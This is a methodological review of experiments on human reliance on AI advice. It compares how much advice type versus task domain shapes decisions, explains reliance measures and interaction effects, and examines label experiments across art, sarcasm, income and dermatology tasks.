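# Does the type of AI advice affect human decisions more than the task does?

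## What the claim says, and how reliance on AI advice is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system answers a question and a person, who is free to follow or ignore the answer, makes the final decision. A dermatologist may see a program's estimate that a mole is malignant before deciding on a biopsy, and judges in parts of the United States have access to a computed estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending when they rule on bail. The arrangement is appealing where full automation raises safety, ethical or legal objections and where people working alone are slow or often wrong. In experiments on this arrangement, researchers give people a series of cases, show them AI output, and record their decisions.

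*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 80 papers on such experiments, in which people diagnosed disease, predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, judged the sentiment of film and beer reviews, estimated house prices and played chess. More of the papers used simple statistical models, such as logistic regression or decision trees, than deep neural networks, and in some the researchers wrote the "AI" output by hand. Lai and colleagues found that researchers often did not justify their choice of task or say how far their results should generalize, and that the choice depended largely on which datasets were available. They also asked whether results on medical diagnosis carry over to bail decisions.

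One possible answer is that the type of advice matters more, because behaviour depends mainly on whether people get advice and in what form, and hardly at all on the task. In this report, AI advice is the AI output that a person sees before making the final decision. Advice type covers any feature of the advice that a designer can set, including who gives it, what it shows and when it appears. Advice format is the part of advice type that concerns what the advice shows, such as an answer alone, a probability, or an answer with an explanation. Whether the advice is correct is not part of its type. The task domain is the subject matter, such as medicine or criminal justice. Task features are measurable properties that differ between tasks, such as difficulty, stakes, the kind of data, and how accurate people and the AI are on their own. Reliance is the degree to which the final decision follows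 the advice.

### Three claims in one

The statement that advice matters more than the task can mean any of the following:

1. Giving people AI advice, where they had none, changes their decisions more than moving them to a different task does.
2. Changing the type of advice changes their decisions more than moving them to a different task does.
3. An effect of advice found in one task holds in other tasks.

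Only the last claim on the list, about transfer, would allow a researcher to study film reviews and draw conclusions about hospitals. It does not follow from the claims about presence and type, which compare the average sizes of two influences. Averages are of little use in predicting whether a particular effect, such as that of adding an explanation, keeps its direction when the subject changes from reviews to X-rays. The claims about presence and type are also independent of each other, since people might rely heavily on any advice but care little about its form.

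How the two effects compare in size also depends on which tasks a researcher picks. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, used three prediction tasks (income, rearrest and dating), selected so that people without advice would be right 60–70% of the time. This suits a study of advice because it leaves people room to improve, but it also removes much of the variation in difficulty through which the task could have affected their decisions.

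A researcher might infer the claim from this literature, but it would be unfair to attribute it to anyone in particular. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) contains a sentence close to it, which lists several influences on advice-taking and adds that other personal and task-related factors "do not have any consistent, significant effect" across the paper's settings. But one of the listed influences, whether people believe that an AI or a human would do the task better, is a feature of the task as a whole. The paper's regression also has no coefficient for the task domain, so it could not measure how much the domain matters. A companion paper, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), goes a little further in treating advice-taking as one general process. It fits a single model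 of behaviour to data from four tasks, although the share of answers people changed after advice ranged from 35% in spotting sarcasm to 56% in recognising cities.

Other work suggests the opposite. A main conclusion of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is that the effectiveness of AI support depends on the task. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants received advice from models whose input variables had been chosen by experts, by an algorithm or by both. The method of choosing had no significant effect on reliance, but people were significantly more likely to rely on the advice in a medical task than in a sports task. That result contradicts the claim about type, but the types of advice differed only slightly, in how the models were built. A change in what appears on the screen could well have affected reliance more.

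### One trial in three tasks

The experiments are easier to compare once it is clear what a participant does in a single trial.

Vodrahalli and colleagues gave practising dermatologists a diagnosis task. Each dermatologist looked at one photograph of a skin lesion and answered the question "Would you biopsy the lesion?" by setting a slider between certain "no" and certain "yes". They then saw advice on the same scale from an image classifier that estimates whether the lesion is malignant. They could then move the slider, and the researchers recorded its position before and after the advice.

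In a rearrest task, a participant reads a defendant's profile and predicts whether the police will arrest that person again, commonly within two years. The AI gives either a yes-or-no prediction or a risk estimate. Most studies ask the participant for a yes or no, though some ask for a probability in steps of ten percentage points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical experiment in which 200 people each judge 20 profiles alone, then judge the same 20 with an AI's recommendation. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi ran an experiment of this kind on bail decisions, using laypeople instead of judges and cases from the database of a real risk-prediction tool.

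Review sentiment is the least demanding of the three tasks. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid jobs online, reads a review and marks it as positive or negative. The AI shows its own label, sometimes with its confidence as a percentage or with the words that most influenced its answer highlighted, and the researchers record the worker's label. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) used this task to study second opinions. The paper says that the set-up could represent data labelling well but probably doesn't represent high-stakes decisions, in which people are likely to take longer, have stronger motives and think more analytically. This is a reason for caution about the claim that results transfer between tasks, and it comes from researchers who had a single-task result of their own to apply.

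The three tasks also differ in where the correct answer comes from. In the rearrest task, it comes from later events, which neither the participant nor the AI can see. In the sentiment task, it comes from human judgement, so a careful reader can usually match it without help, and the AI may mainly help by catching lapses of attention. Lai and colleagues doubted that results from tasks like sentiment would extend to tasks where a model may find patterns that people miss.

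### Answering first, or seeing the advice from the start

The dermatologists answered twice, as in the judge-advisor design from the psychology of advice. In this design, the participant (the judge) gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. In the alternative, the concurrent design, the participant sees the case and the advice together and answers once.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers. In 20 of them, participants made a decision before seeing the advice, and in four they saw the advice at once, with some papers using both designs. The review covered only papers that measure whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Most of these measures require an initial decision, so the proportion of papers that collect one is probably lower in the wider literature. In the broader survey by Lai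 and colleagues, asking people to predict before they see the model's output was one intervention among many.

The first answer shows whether a person whose final decision matches the advice changed their mind or had already reached the same decision. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording the initial decision. In a concurrent design, researchers can still compare a group that gets advice with a group that gets none. This shows the average influence of the advice, but not which decisions it changed.

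Asking people for a first answer makes them work through the case before they see the AI's advice, which may change the behaviour being studied. Timing is part of advice type, so comparing a judge-advisor study of diagnosis with a concurrent study of review sentiment changes both the task and the advice type. The comparison therefore can't show which of them produced a difference.

### Measures for answers on a scale

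When the answer is a number, or a position on a slider, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose that someone first answers 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60. They have moved 20 points out of a possible 40, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that they did not move and a weight of 1 that they adopted the advice outright, while a negative weight means that they moved away from it. The fraction has no value when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes very large when the two are close, so researchers cap it. The usual cap is 1; Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed values up to 5, so as to capture people who ended up more confident than the advice. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis has the fraction upside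 down, which would turn the 0.5 above into 2.)

Very different responses to advice can produce the same average weight. The mean is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the advice, and also if half the people adopt it fully and the other half ignore it.

### Measures for choices between two options

Most of the tasks offer two options, and for these the simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice. It is also the easiest to misread, because a person and an AI can often reach the same answer independently. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases, and with only two options their wrong answers match. They therefore agree in 62% of cases even if the person never looks at the advice. On another task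 where each is right 90% of the time, again with independent errors, they agree in 82% of cases. A researcher comparing raw agreement would find a difference of 20 percentage points between the two tasks, even though the advice had no effect in either.

The four lay tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used were similar in difficulty, so the reported unaided accuracies give a much narrower spread under the same assumption, from about 58% for dating paintings to about 63% for recognising cities. Assuming independence is a simplification, because people and AI systems often fail on the same hard cases, which raises agreement even when neither influences the other.

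Switching avoids the problem by counting only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. It is the share of those cases in which the person adopts the advice. Guo and colleagues define reliance in nearly the same way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own. Switching doesn't measure whether the change was wise. In the example, the person and the AI disagree in 38 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those 38. A person who switches in exactly half of the disagreements could end with an accuracy anywhere from 61% to 89%, depending on which half.

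Overreliance and underreliance take into account whether the advice is correct. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. The table gives the value of each measure in the two imaginary tasks above for people whom the advice does not influence.

| Measure | What it counts | Person 70% right, AI 80% right | Both 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 62% | 82% |
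| Switching | moves to the advice, out of cases of initial disagreement | 0% | 0% |
| Overreliance | final decisions that match wrong advice, out of cases with wrong advice | 30% | 10% |
| Underreliance | final decisions that reject correct advice, out of cases with correct advice | 30% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | correct final decisions, out of all decisions | 70% | 90% |

Someone who ignores the AI can still have an "overreliance" of 30% because they happen to make the same mistakes as the AI. Some researchers therefore use a narrower measure. The formula in Raees and Papangelis includes only cases where the advice led people to change a correct first answer to an incorrect one, as a share of initial disagreements. The same person scores zero on this formula, so two papers can report very different overreliance for identical behaviour.

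Two measures from 2023 split the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports both for two tasks. Participants judging art switched to correct advice 31% of the time and rejected wrong advice 67% of the time. In a dermatology task, the figures were 10% and 85%. These gaps are large, and chance agreement does not distort the measures. But the art participants were not experts and the dermatology participants were professionals, so the gaps may be due to the people as much as the task.

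The most common measure is final accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 papers. In a two-option task, it is the same as what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) explains that these are the only ways to reach a correct answer in such a task. With three or more options, the two measures can differ, because a person can reject a wrong answer and then choose a different wrong one.

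Accuracy also depends on how hard the task is, with or without advice, so many researchers instead report the gain over unaided accuracy. But the task limits how large that gain can be. People who switched to the AI's answer whenever it was right and never when it was wrong would gain 24 percentage points in the first imaginary task and 9 in the second.

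## What would let a result from one task be applied to another

A result from one task applies to another when the advice has about the same effect in both. This depends on how advice and task interact, which a researcher can measure separately from the average effect of either.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a researcher runs two tasks, A and B. In each, one group gets no advice, one sees only the AI's answer, and one sees the answer with an explanation. The researcher counts how often people's answers match the AI's, including in the group that gets no advice. The table gives invented results.

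| | No advice | Answer alone | Answer with explanation | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 20% | 40% | 70% | 43.3% |
| Task B | 20% | 70% | 40% | 43.3% |
| Advice average | 20% | 55% | 55% | 43.3% |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the other. The task has no main effect, since the two task averages are equal. Advice has a large main effect, since agreement rises from 20% without it to an average of 55% with either form. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other, and it is the difference between the actual results and those the main effects predict. Here the main effects predict 55% in all four cells with advice, and the actual figures are 15 points above or below that.

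Analysis of variance divides the variation among the six cells into shares. The squared distances of the cells from the overall average add up to about 2,533. If each cell had the average for its type of advice, the total would be about 1,633, so advice accounts for 64% of the variation. The interaction accounts for the other 900, or 36%, which is the sum of the four squared deviations of 15 points.

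Adding an explanation to the answer raises agreement by 30 points in task A and lowers it by 30 in task B. Someone who studied only A and recommended explanations for B would therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect. A researcher who reported only the main effects would leave out this reversal, but could still truthfully write that advice explained most of the variation and the task explained none.

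A result can also apply to another task when the task accounts for more of the variation than the advice does. Suppose the three figures are 20%, 40% and 50% in task C, and 50%, 70% and 80% in task D. The task now accounts for 59% of the variation and advice for 41%. But there is no interaction, meaning that every change of advice has the same effect in both tasks, so a result from C about changing the advice would apply to D without adjustment.

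The shares also depend on how widely the researcher varied each factor. If we remove the no-advice group from A and B, the share due to advice falls from 64% to zero, because the two remaining advice types have the same average. The interaction's share rises to 100%, even though people's behavior hasn't changed. The choice of tasks affects the shares in the same way, so a claim that advice matters more than the task is always about the particular advice types and tasks being compared.

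Some interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. If advice raises agreement from 40% to 60% in one task and from 80% to 90% in another, the effect is 20 points in the first and 10 in the second, but the odds of agreement increase by a factor of 2.25 in both. A hospital that wants to know how many diagnoses will change needs the difference in points, while a psychologist looking for a common process might prefer the odds ratio. The reversal between A and B is more serious because it remains on any scale that keeps the percentages in the same order.

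### Predicting the effect in a new task

Real experiments also have sampling error. Suppose explanations raise reliance by 10 points in one task, with a standard error of 2 (the typical error from testing a limited number of people). The 95% interval for that task is about 6 to 14 points, which looks solid.

Now suppose the interaction is large enough that the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 8 points. A prediction for a new task then has three sources of error: the sampling error of 2 points, the difference between the studied task's true effect and the average across tasks, and the difference between the new task's true effect and that average. Each of the two differences has a standard deviation of 8. The variances add up to 4 + 64 + 64 = 132, so the prediction error has a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −12 to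 32. If the effects follow a normal distribution and the researcher knows nothing else about the tasks, there is roughly a one in five chance that explanations would reduce reliance in the new task.

Testing more people would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. Even with an unlimited number of participants, it would still run from about −12 to 32. Testing ten tasks with the same precision would narrow it to about −6 to 26. Adding more tasks after that would help little, since a new task could still differ from the average. To narrow the interval further, the researcher would need to learn which task features make the effect larger or smaller. If the standard deviation between tasks were only 1 point, the interval from a single task would be about 5 to 15, and the result would apply well to another task.

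The standard deviation between tasks is therefore the most important number, and it can't be estimated from a single task. Two tasks give a very poor estimate. Even ignoring sampling error within each task, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from a little under half the observed value to about 32 times it. With ten tasks, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. Experiments on AI advice that compare tasks usually include only a few, although one on sycophancy (an AI's tendency to agree with its user) used 30.

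### Tasks as a sample from a population

Language researchers met the same problem with words. According to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised it in 1964, and Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" made it prominent. The fallacy is to test a few words, analyse the data as if those were the only words of interest, and draw a conclusion about language in general.

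*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* gives an example from brain imaging. A paper comparing responses to "chair", "house" and "tree" with responses to "run", "pay" and "speak" might have a title about those six words or about nouns and verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but it needs evidence that the result would hold for other nouns and verbs. A title about "AI explanations" similarly generalizes beyond what was tested when the experiment used one set of defendants' profiles.

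Ignoring this source of variation can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and examined tests that treat only the people, or only the words, as a sample. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. The invented figures above give a similar result for tasks. If explanations had an average effect of zero across all tasks, with the same standard deviation of 8 and standard error of 2, about 63% of single-task experiments would still find a statistically significant effect, half of them positive and half negative. Most of these effects would be real in their own tasks. The literature would therefore look contradictory even if every experiment were sound.

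Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) that a hypothesis in words and the statistical model that tests it should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, but that in much of psychology they do not. The concern is older than his paper. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, a history of social psychology's debates about itself, quotes Epstein's view that even a replicable result was unlikely to be general enough "across minor variations in stimulus conditions" to be useful.

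The blog post also points out that treating the materials as fixed is sometimes reasonable. A court that tests a risk tool only to learn how its own judges will use it needs a good sample of its own cases, because defendants' profiles vary, but it doesn't need a sample of tasks. An experiment has to cover more kinds of variation when its conclusion is meant to apply more widely.

The statistical remedy is to model the materials as random draws from a larger set. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial on such models, describes the stimuli in an experiment as a random sample of those the researcher could have presented. That assumption is plausible for film reviews drawn from a database, but it is much harder to defend for tasks, because nobody has a list of all the decisions people make with AI advice, and researchers don't choose tasks at random.

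### Which tasks researchers have used

Two reviews list the tasks in the experiments they cover. Lai and colleagues grouped theirs into nine categories, and Raees and Papangelis used five. The table combines the main entries.

| Domain | Tasks in Lai and colleagues | Tasks in Raees and Papangelis |
|---|---|---|
| Law and public services | rearrest, bail outcomes, risk of child maltreatment | rearrest |
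| Medicine | diagnosis, searching cancer images, assessing stroke rehabilitation, coding clinical notes | diagnosis, drug prescription |
| Business and work | income, loans, sales, house prices, promotion, sorting emails | income, loans, banking, occupation |
| Education | grades, admissions, dropout, law-school test questions | student performance, admissions, analytical reasoning |
| Leisure | music and film recommendation, speed dating, quizzes, chess | birds, mazes, trip planning, logic puzzles, film reviews |
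| General or artificial | review sentiment, recognising images, counting jellybeans, medicine for aliens | hotel reviews, handwritten digits, leaves |

Studies have used many tasks, but the tasks resemble each other in ways that affect whether results apply elsewhere. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 papers used laypeople or crowdworkers, and about 45% used tasks that did not match the participants' expertise. Fourteen papers included choices between two options and ten included choices among several, while only one had a task that required a numerical value. Seven papers used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers have rarely measured appropriate reliance on generative AI, whose output often has no single correct answer. An average over these tasks would therefore be a poor guide to how a lawyer uses a draft written by a language model.

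Lai and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the earlier literature. Most studies took their tasks from high-stakes domains, but few used experts as participants. Researchers chose tasks that had available datasets, so rearrest prediction was popular and hiring received little attention, despite public concern about AI in hiring. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, surveyed 127 papers and found little justification for the choice of tasks. One paper's stated reason was that the domain had plenty of datasets, and another's was that earlier studies had used the same task.

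The subject matter is a poor basis for deciding which tasks are alike. Lai and colleagues call it "not useful for evaluating generalizability", because medicine includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating medical notes. They suggest comparing tasks on four other dimensions:

- risk, meaning the stakes and the possible effect on society
- the expertise that the task requires
- subjectivity, or whether there is a correct answer at all
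- whether the AI emulates human judgement or may discover patterns that people miss

Labels such as "high-stakes" and "low-stakes" can be hard to apply. Lai and colleagues regard finance and business tasks as mostly high-stakes and include house-price prediction among them, but Salimzadeh and colleagues list it as low-stakes. About 68% of the papers Salimzadeh and colleagues surveyed did not state the level of risk, so the surveyors had to judge it themselves. They classed 55% of tasks as low-stakes and 40% as high-stakes. They propose comparing tasks by complexity, based partly on how many pieces of information a person has to process.

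Salimzadeh and colleagues also separated actual decisions from proxy tasks, in which participants predict what the AI will answer. Proxy tasks made up 14% of their sample. They cite earlier work in which results from proxy tasks failed to predict those from actual decisions. Results from one experiment may therefore not predict those from another with the same dataset and topic, if participants predict the AI's answer in one and make their own decisions in the other.

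### Mapping the space of possible experiments

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more systematic way to choose tasks. The title refers to Allen Newell's complaint, about fifty years earlier, that psychologists tested yes-or-no questions one at a time without the answers combining into a broader understanding. Almaatouq and colleagues think the problem persists because researchers hold most features of an experiment constant and don't record how their experiments differ from others. When two experiments disagree, nobody can tell whether one is wrong or the effect really differs between their settings. Meta-analysis can't fully solve this problem because it depends on comparable studies.

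Their alternative, integrative experiment design, has three steps. Researchers first define a design space, in which each dimension is a feature of the setting or the participants that might change the effect, and each point is a possible experiment. They then run experiments at a sample of points. Finally, they build a theory that predicts the results across the space, including at untested points.

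Almaatouq and colleagues use the example of whether a group outperforms the same number of individuals working alone, which may depend on the task, the members and how they communicate. They estimate that the literature would yield more than 50 such dimensions, including whether people can divide the task into parts and whether they can demonstrate that an answer is correct. They quote the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who wrote in 1947 that sampling situations may matter more than sampling people, since "individuals are probably on the whole much more alike than are situations".

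The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With two values on each dimension, 8 dimensions give 256 combinations, 20 give over a million and 30 give over a billion. Researchers can't test them all, so Almaatouq and colleagues suggest active learning. A team tests a few randomly chosen combinations, fits a model that predicts the results for the rest, and uses the model to choose the most informative experiments to run next. The new results test the model's predictions and improve it.

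A version for AI advice could start much smaller. The four dimensions from Lai and colleagues, with two values each, give 16 kinds of task. Testing each kind with no advice, an answer alone, and an answer with an explanation gives 48 conditions. This study could show whether the effect of explanations depends on, for example, expertise. It would need several tasks of each kind to separate that from the peculiarities of individual tasks.

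*Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) summarizes and answers the many published commentaries on the proposal. Olsson and Galesic asked where the dimensions would come from, since taking them from past studies would carry over those studies' biases. This objection applies strongly to AI advice, where available datasets have determined so many of the tasks. Primbs and colleagues warned that critics could dismiss any conclusion by pointing to a factor the researchers had left out. Gollwitzer and Prager argued that researchers can define each dimension in many ways, which may make the space infinite. The disagreement over the stakes of predicting house prices is a small example of this.

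Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the dimensions can change as results come in. If experiments at the same point keep giving different results, a dimension is missing and researchers should look for it. Researchers can drop a dimension as irrelevant if experiments at the points it separates give the same result. Almaatouq and colleagues add that ordinary experiments have the same problems of definition and omission. Their reply is fair, but it gives little help to someone who must decide today whether a result on film reviews applies to X-rays.

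Holleman and colleagues prefer Brunswik's own method, representative design, in which researchers sample situations from the environment where people will actually act. For a hospital, this would mean drawing cases from its normal workload, including easy and dull ones. Almaatouq and colleagues agree that this suits researchers who want to generalize to existing conditions, but they also defend testing unusual conditions, because environments change and designers can create new ones. Both aims are reasonable for AI advice, since hospitals need to know about the systems they have and designers about systems that don't exist yet.

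Mandel objects, more pessimistically, that some behaviour may have so many interacting causes that a result at one point reveals nothing about any other, or even about the same point at a later time. Almaatouq and colleagues accept this possibility but say their method would at least detect it. In that case, applied research could still help in the exact setting where it took place.

### When a single task is enough

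The opposing view is that generality comes from theory. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni's paper, argues that observing an effect in many settings doesn't explain what the settings have in common. It adds that past behaviour is an especially poor guide in psychology, because people act differently as their knowledge changes. An experiment with 30 tasks and a simple classifier would therefore still not show how people respond to AI advice once they have used language models for years.

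On this view, a single task can be enough if researchers know what mechanism produces the effect and that it also operates in the new task. Physics works this way, and Almaatouq and colleagues say that a few areas of social science do too, such as auction design. In AI advice, for example, a task with only two options limits how much accuracy can improve. That limit follows from arithmetic, so researchers don't need to check it in a sample of tasks.

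Psychological mechanisms are less certain. Raees and Papangelis describe an account in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the value of a correct answer. On this account, people would be less likely to overrely when deciding whether an email to their boss is professional than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. If the account is right, a researcher who has measured overreliance on tweets can predict that it will be lower for the email, instead of assuming it will be the same. But the researcher needs to know how much effort checking takes and how much a correct answer matters in each task, and can test the account only by varying them. A good theory therefore lets researchers test fewer tasks, because they can choose the few that would best reveal an error in it.

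Kellen and colleagues, who wrote one of the commentaries, point to memory research as a field where theory and separate experiments have built up reliable knowledge. In their replies, Almaatouq and colleagues accept that this can work where an outcome has few important causes. They add that memory researchers share standard tasks, which makes their experiments easier to compare, but that even this field has had trouble combining its findings. In research on AI advice, outcomes have many plausible causes and few tasks are standard, so the case for relying on one experiment at a time is weaker.

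A plausible reason why an explanation helps people with one task can fail to hold for another, as with explanations that highlight what the AI attended to. In a text, highlighting marks the important words, so a reader can quickly see what the AI's answer depended on. Lai and colleagues report that these explanations were of limited use for classifying images, and suggest that highlighted areas of a picture may be noisy and confusing. A researcher who had tested only text might conclude that highlighting helps people by directing their attention to the evidence. To apply that conclusion to X-rays, the researcher would also have to know whether people can interpret the highlighted areas.

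## Experiments that change the adviser in several tasks

In several experiments, researchers made the same change to the adviser in more than one task. They changed the label on the advice, the kind of mistakes the adviser made, the number of advisers, or the values behind the advice. Most of these experiments used only three or four tasks.

### The same advice under two labels

Vodrahalli and colleagues asked whether people use advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. They gave each of 436 people in the United States one of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, deciding whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or judging from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Each task had 32 items with two possible answers.

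Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned people to see advice beside a small icon of either a person or a computer. Both icons came with the same advice, which was the average answer of about 50 people who had done the task earlier. In a random half of cases, the researchers moved this average by a fifth of the scale, toward or away from the correct answer. They told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate and gave no feedback on individual items, so participants couldn't find out how accurate it really was.

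| | Art period | City | Sarcasm | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 147 | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Accuracy before advice | 65.7% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy of the advice | 76.6% | 80.5% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Gain in accuracy, AI label | 11.8 points | 6.2 points | 3.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Gain in accuracy, human label | 7.1 points | 3.7 points | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Answers changed, AI label | 52.3% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 47.5% |
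| Answers changed, human label | 46.0% | 48.2% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| Who most people thought does better | AI (66.7%) | AI (62.0%) | people (80.0%) | AI (66.0%) |

Advice improved accuracy in every task under both labels. With the AI label, the gain ranged from 3.3 to 11.8 points across tasks, a difference of 8.5 points. Changing the label within a task changed the gain by at most 4.7 points, in the art task, and did not change it in the sarcasm task. The contrast between task and label is greater for the share of answers that people changed, which varied by 20.5 points between tasks under the AI label but by at most 6.4 points between labels within a task. Analysis of variance on the eight shares, as for tasks A and B above, attributes 77% of the variation to the task, 6% to the label and 17% to the interaction. For the gains in accuracy, the figures are 78%, 13% and 9%.

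These percentages do not account for sampling error, and they compare a very small change in the advice, a different icon, with a change of the whole task. Each task also had a different group of participants, with an average age of 26 in the city task and 33 in the art task. The accuracy of the advice varied too, as did its advantage over people working alone, which was 10.9 points for art, 8.0 for cities, 5.8 for sarcasm and 2.9 for income. The gains under the human label follow the same order, and those under the AI label almost do. Much of the apparent effect of the task on accuracy may therefore come from how much more accurate the advice was than people working alone.

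That explanation works less well for the share of changed answers. Participants all read the same figure of 80%, so they had no direct way to learn that the advice was better in one task than another. They still changed far fewer answers about sarcasm than about cities.

### Whether people use advice, and how they use it

Vodrahalli and colleagues explain their results with a two-stage "activation-integration" model. A person first decides whether to use the advice (activation) and, if so, then decides how far to move their answer (integration). People counted as activated on an item if they moved the slider by at least the width of its knob, which was 3.5% of the scale.

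The label affected only the first stage, which is whether people changed their answers at all. Among the changed answers, the distribution of the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two labels in any of the four tasks. An average weight of advice across all answers would not have separated the two stages.

The researchers then fitted one regression for each stage to the data from all four tasks, allowing for differences between people and between items. In the activation stage, people were less likely to move when they were confident in their first answer. An increase of one standard deviation in their confidence multiplied the odds of moving by about 0.56, while the same increase in the confidence of the advice multiplied them by 1.24. People were also much less likely to move if the advice favoured their first answer, partly because those already at the end of the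 slider could not move any further. The AI label had no clear average effect. In the integration stage, people's own confidence and their agreement with the advice again mattered most.

Several of the strongest influences thus concern a particular person's answer to a particular item, and an average over the whole task would hide them. The paper states that other personal and task-related factors have no consistent effect. That is reasonable for the personal factors in the regression, which were age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and programming experience. For example, age affected integration in the American data, but this effect did not reappear in samples from Britain and Asia. But the raw shares of changed answers suggest that some features of the task matter a good deal.

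### Beliefs about who is better at the task

The AI label made people about 6 points more likely to use the advice in each of the art, city and income tasks, but 5.8 points less likely to use it in the sarcasm task. An experiment with only the art task would not have shown this reversal.

Vodrahalli and colleagues traced this reversal to what people believed about the task. They asked each participant whether an AI or the average person would do better at it. Most people favoured the AI in the three tasks where labelling the advice as AI increased its use, and 80% favoured people at detecting sarcasm. In the regression, participants who thought their kind of adviser was better at the task were more likely to use the advice. An increase of one standard deviation in this belief multiplied the odds of using the advice by 1.28, which would raise a rate of 45% to about 51%. Belief had almost no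 effect on how far people shifted their answers once they had decided to change them.

The regression has no term for the label's effect in each task. But the researchers coded belief as positive when it favoured the source the participant was given, so the belief variable combines the label with an opinion about the task and can account for the reversal.

Vodrahalli and colleagues call the label's effect on use statistically significant, but only about 50 people saw each label in three of the tasks, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. Individual switching rates in *More Isn't Always Better* had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. If people varied as much in this study, each difference between labels would have a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and no single difference would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The difference between the label's effect in the sarcasm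 task and its average effect in the other three is about 12 points, which would be around twice its standard error. The regression gives firmer evidence, because its coefficient for belief is about four times its standard error.

The researchers repeated the art and sarcasm tasks with about 200 people in Britain and 200 in several Asian countries. Majorities in both groups again favoured the AI for art and people for sarcasm. The coefficient for belief was similar in Britain (0.217) and the United States (0.244), but smaller and not significant in Asia (0.101).

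Belief was less informative within a single task. In a further experiment, the researchers gave new groups the same art advice but described it as 65% or 95% accurate. The coefficient for belief was close to zero in the 65% group, positive in the original 80% group and negative in the 95% group, but none was clearly different from zero. The groups were small, so this doesn't refute the account, but it suggests that the evidence for it depends heavily on pooling several tasks in which people hold different beliefs.

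Most participants answered the question after finishing the items, so their experience of the advice could have influenced their answers. The researchers asked some people both before and after and found no systematic change. But they didn't change anyone's belief experimentally, so something else that differs between the tasks could still be responsible.

People's beliefs about which source is better also don't explain the largest difference. People used human advice least often for sarcasm, on 39.8% of items, compared with 46.0% for art and 48.2% for cities. If they had used advice mainly according to which source they thought was better, they should have used human advice most often for sarcasm. Beliefs about AI and people can therefore help predict which label will be more persuasive in a new task, but not how often people will take advice of either kind. That may depend more on how sure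 they are of their own answers.

### From crowdworkers to dermatologists

In the same paper, Vodrahalli and colleagues ran the biopsy task described earlier with 37 dermatologists, most practising in the United States. This time the advice came from a real AI, which was right on 83.3% of the lesions. The researchers again labelled the same advice as AI or human.

Labeling the advice as AI or human made almost no difference. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0% with the AI label and from 67.9% to 74.2% with the human label, and activation was 29.7% and 29.8%, respectively. In the lay art task, where accuracy before advice was similar, accuracy rose 4.7 points more with the AI label than with the human label.

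With fewer than 40 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect on activation as large as the one in the lay tasks. The human adviser was also an anonymous stranger, whereas a dermatologist who wants a second opinion would normally ask a colleague they know. The evidence that belief works the same way among experts is weak. Vodrahalli and colleagues write that the sign of its coefficient matches their earlier results, but their table gives a negative coefficient for activation (−0.283), with a standard error larger than 0.283. The clearest new result is that more experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice.

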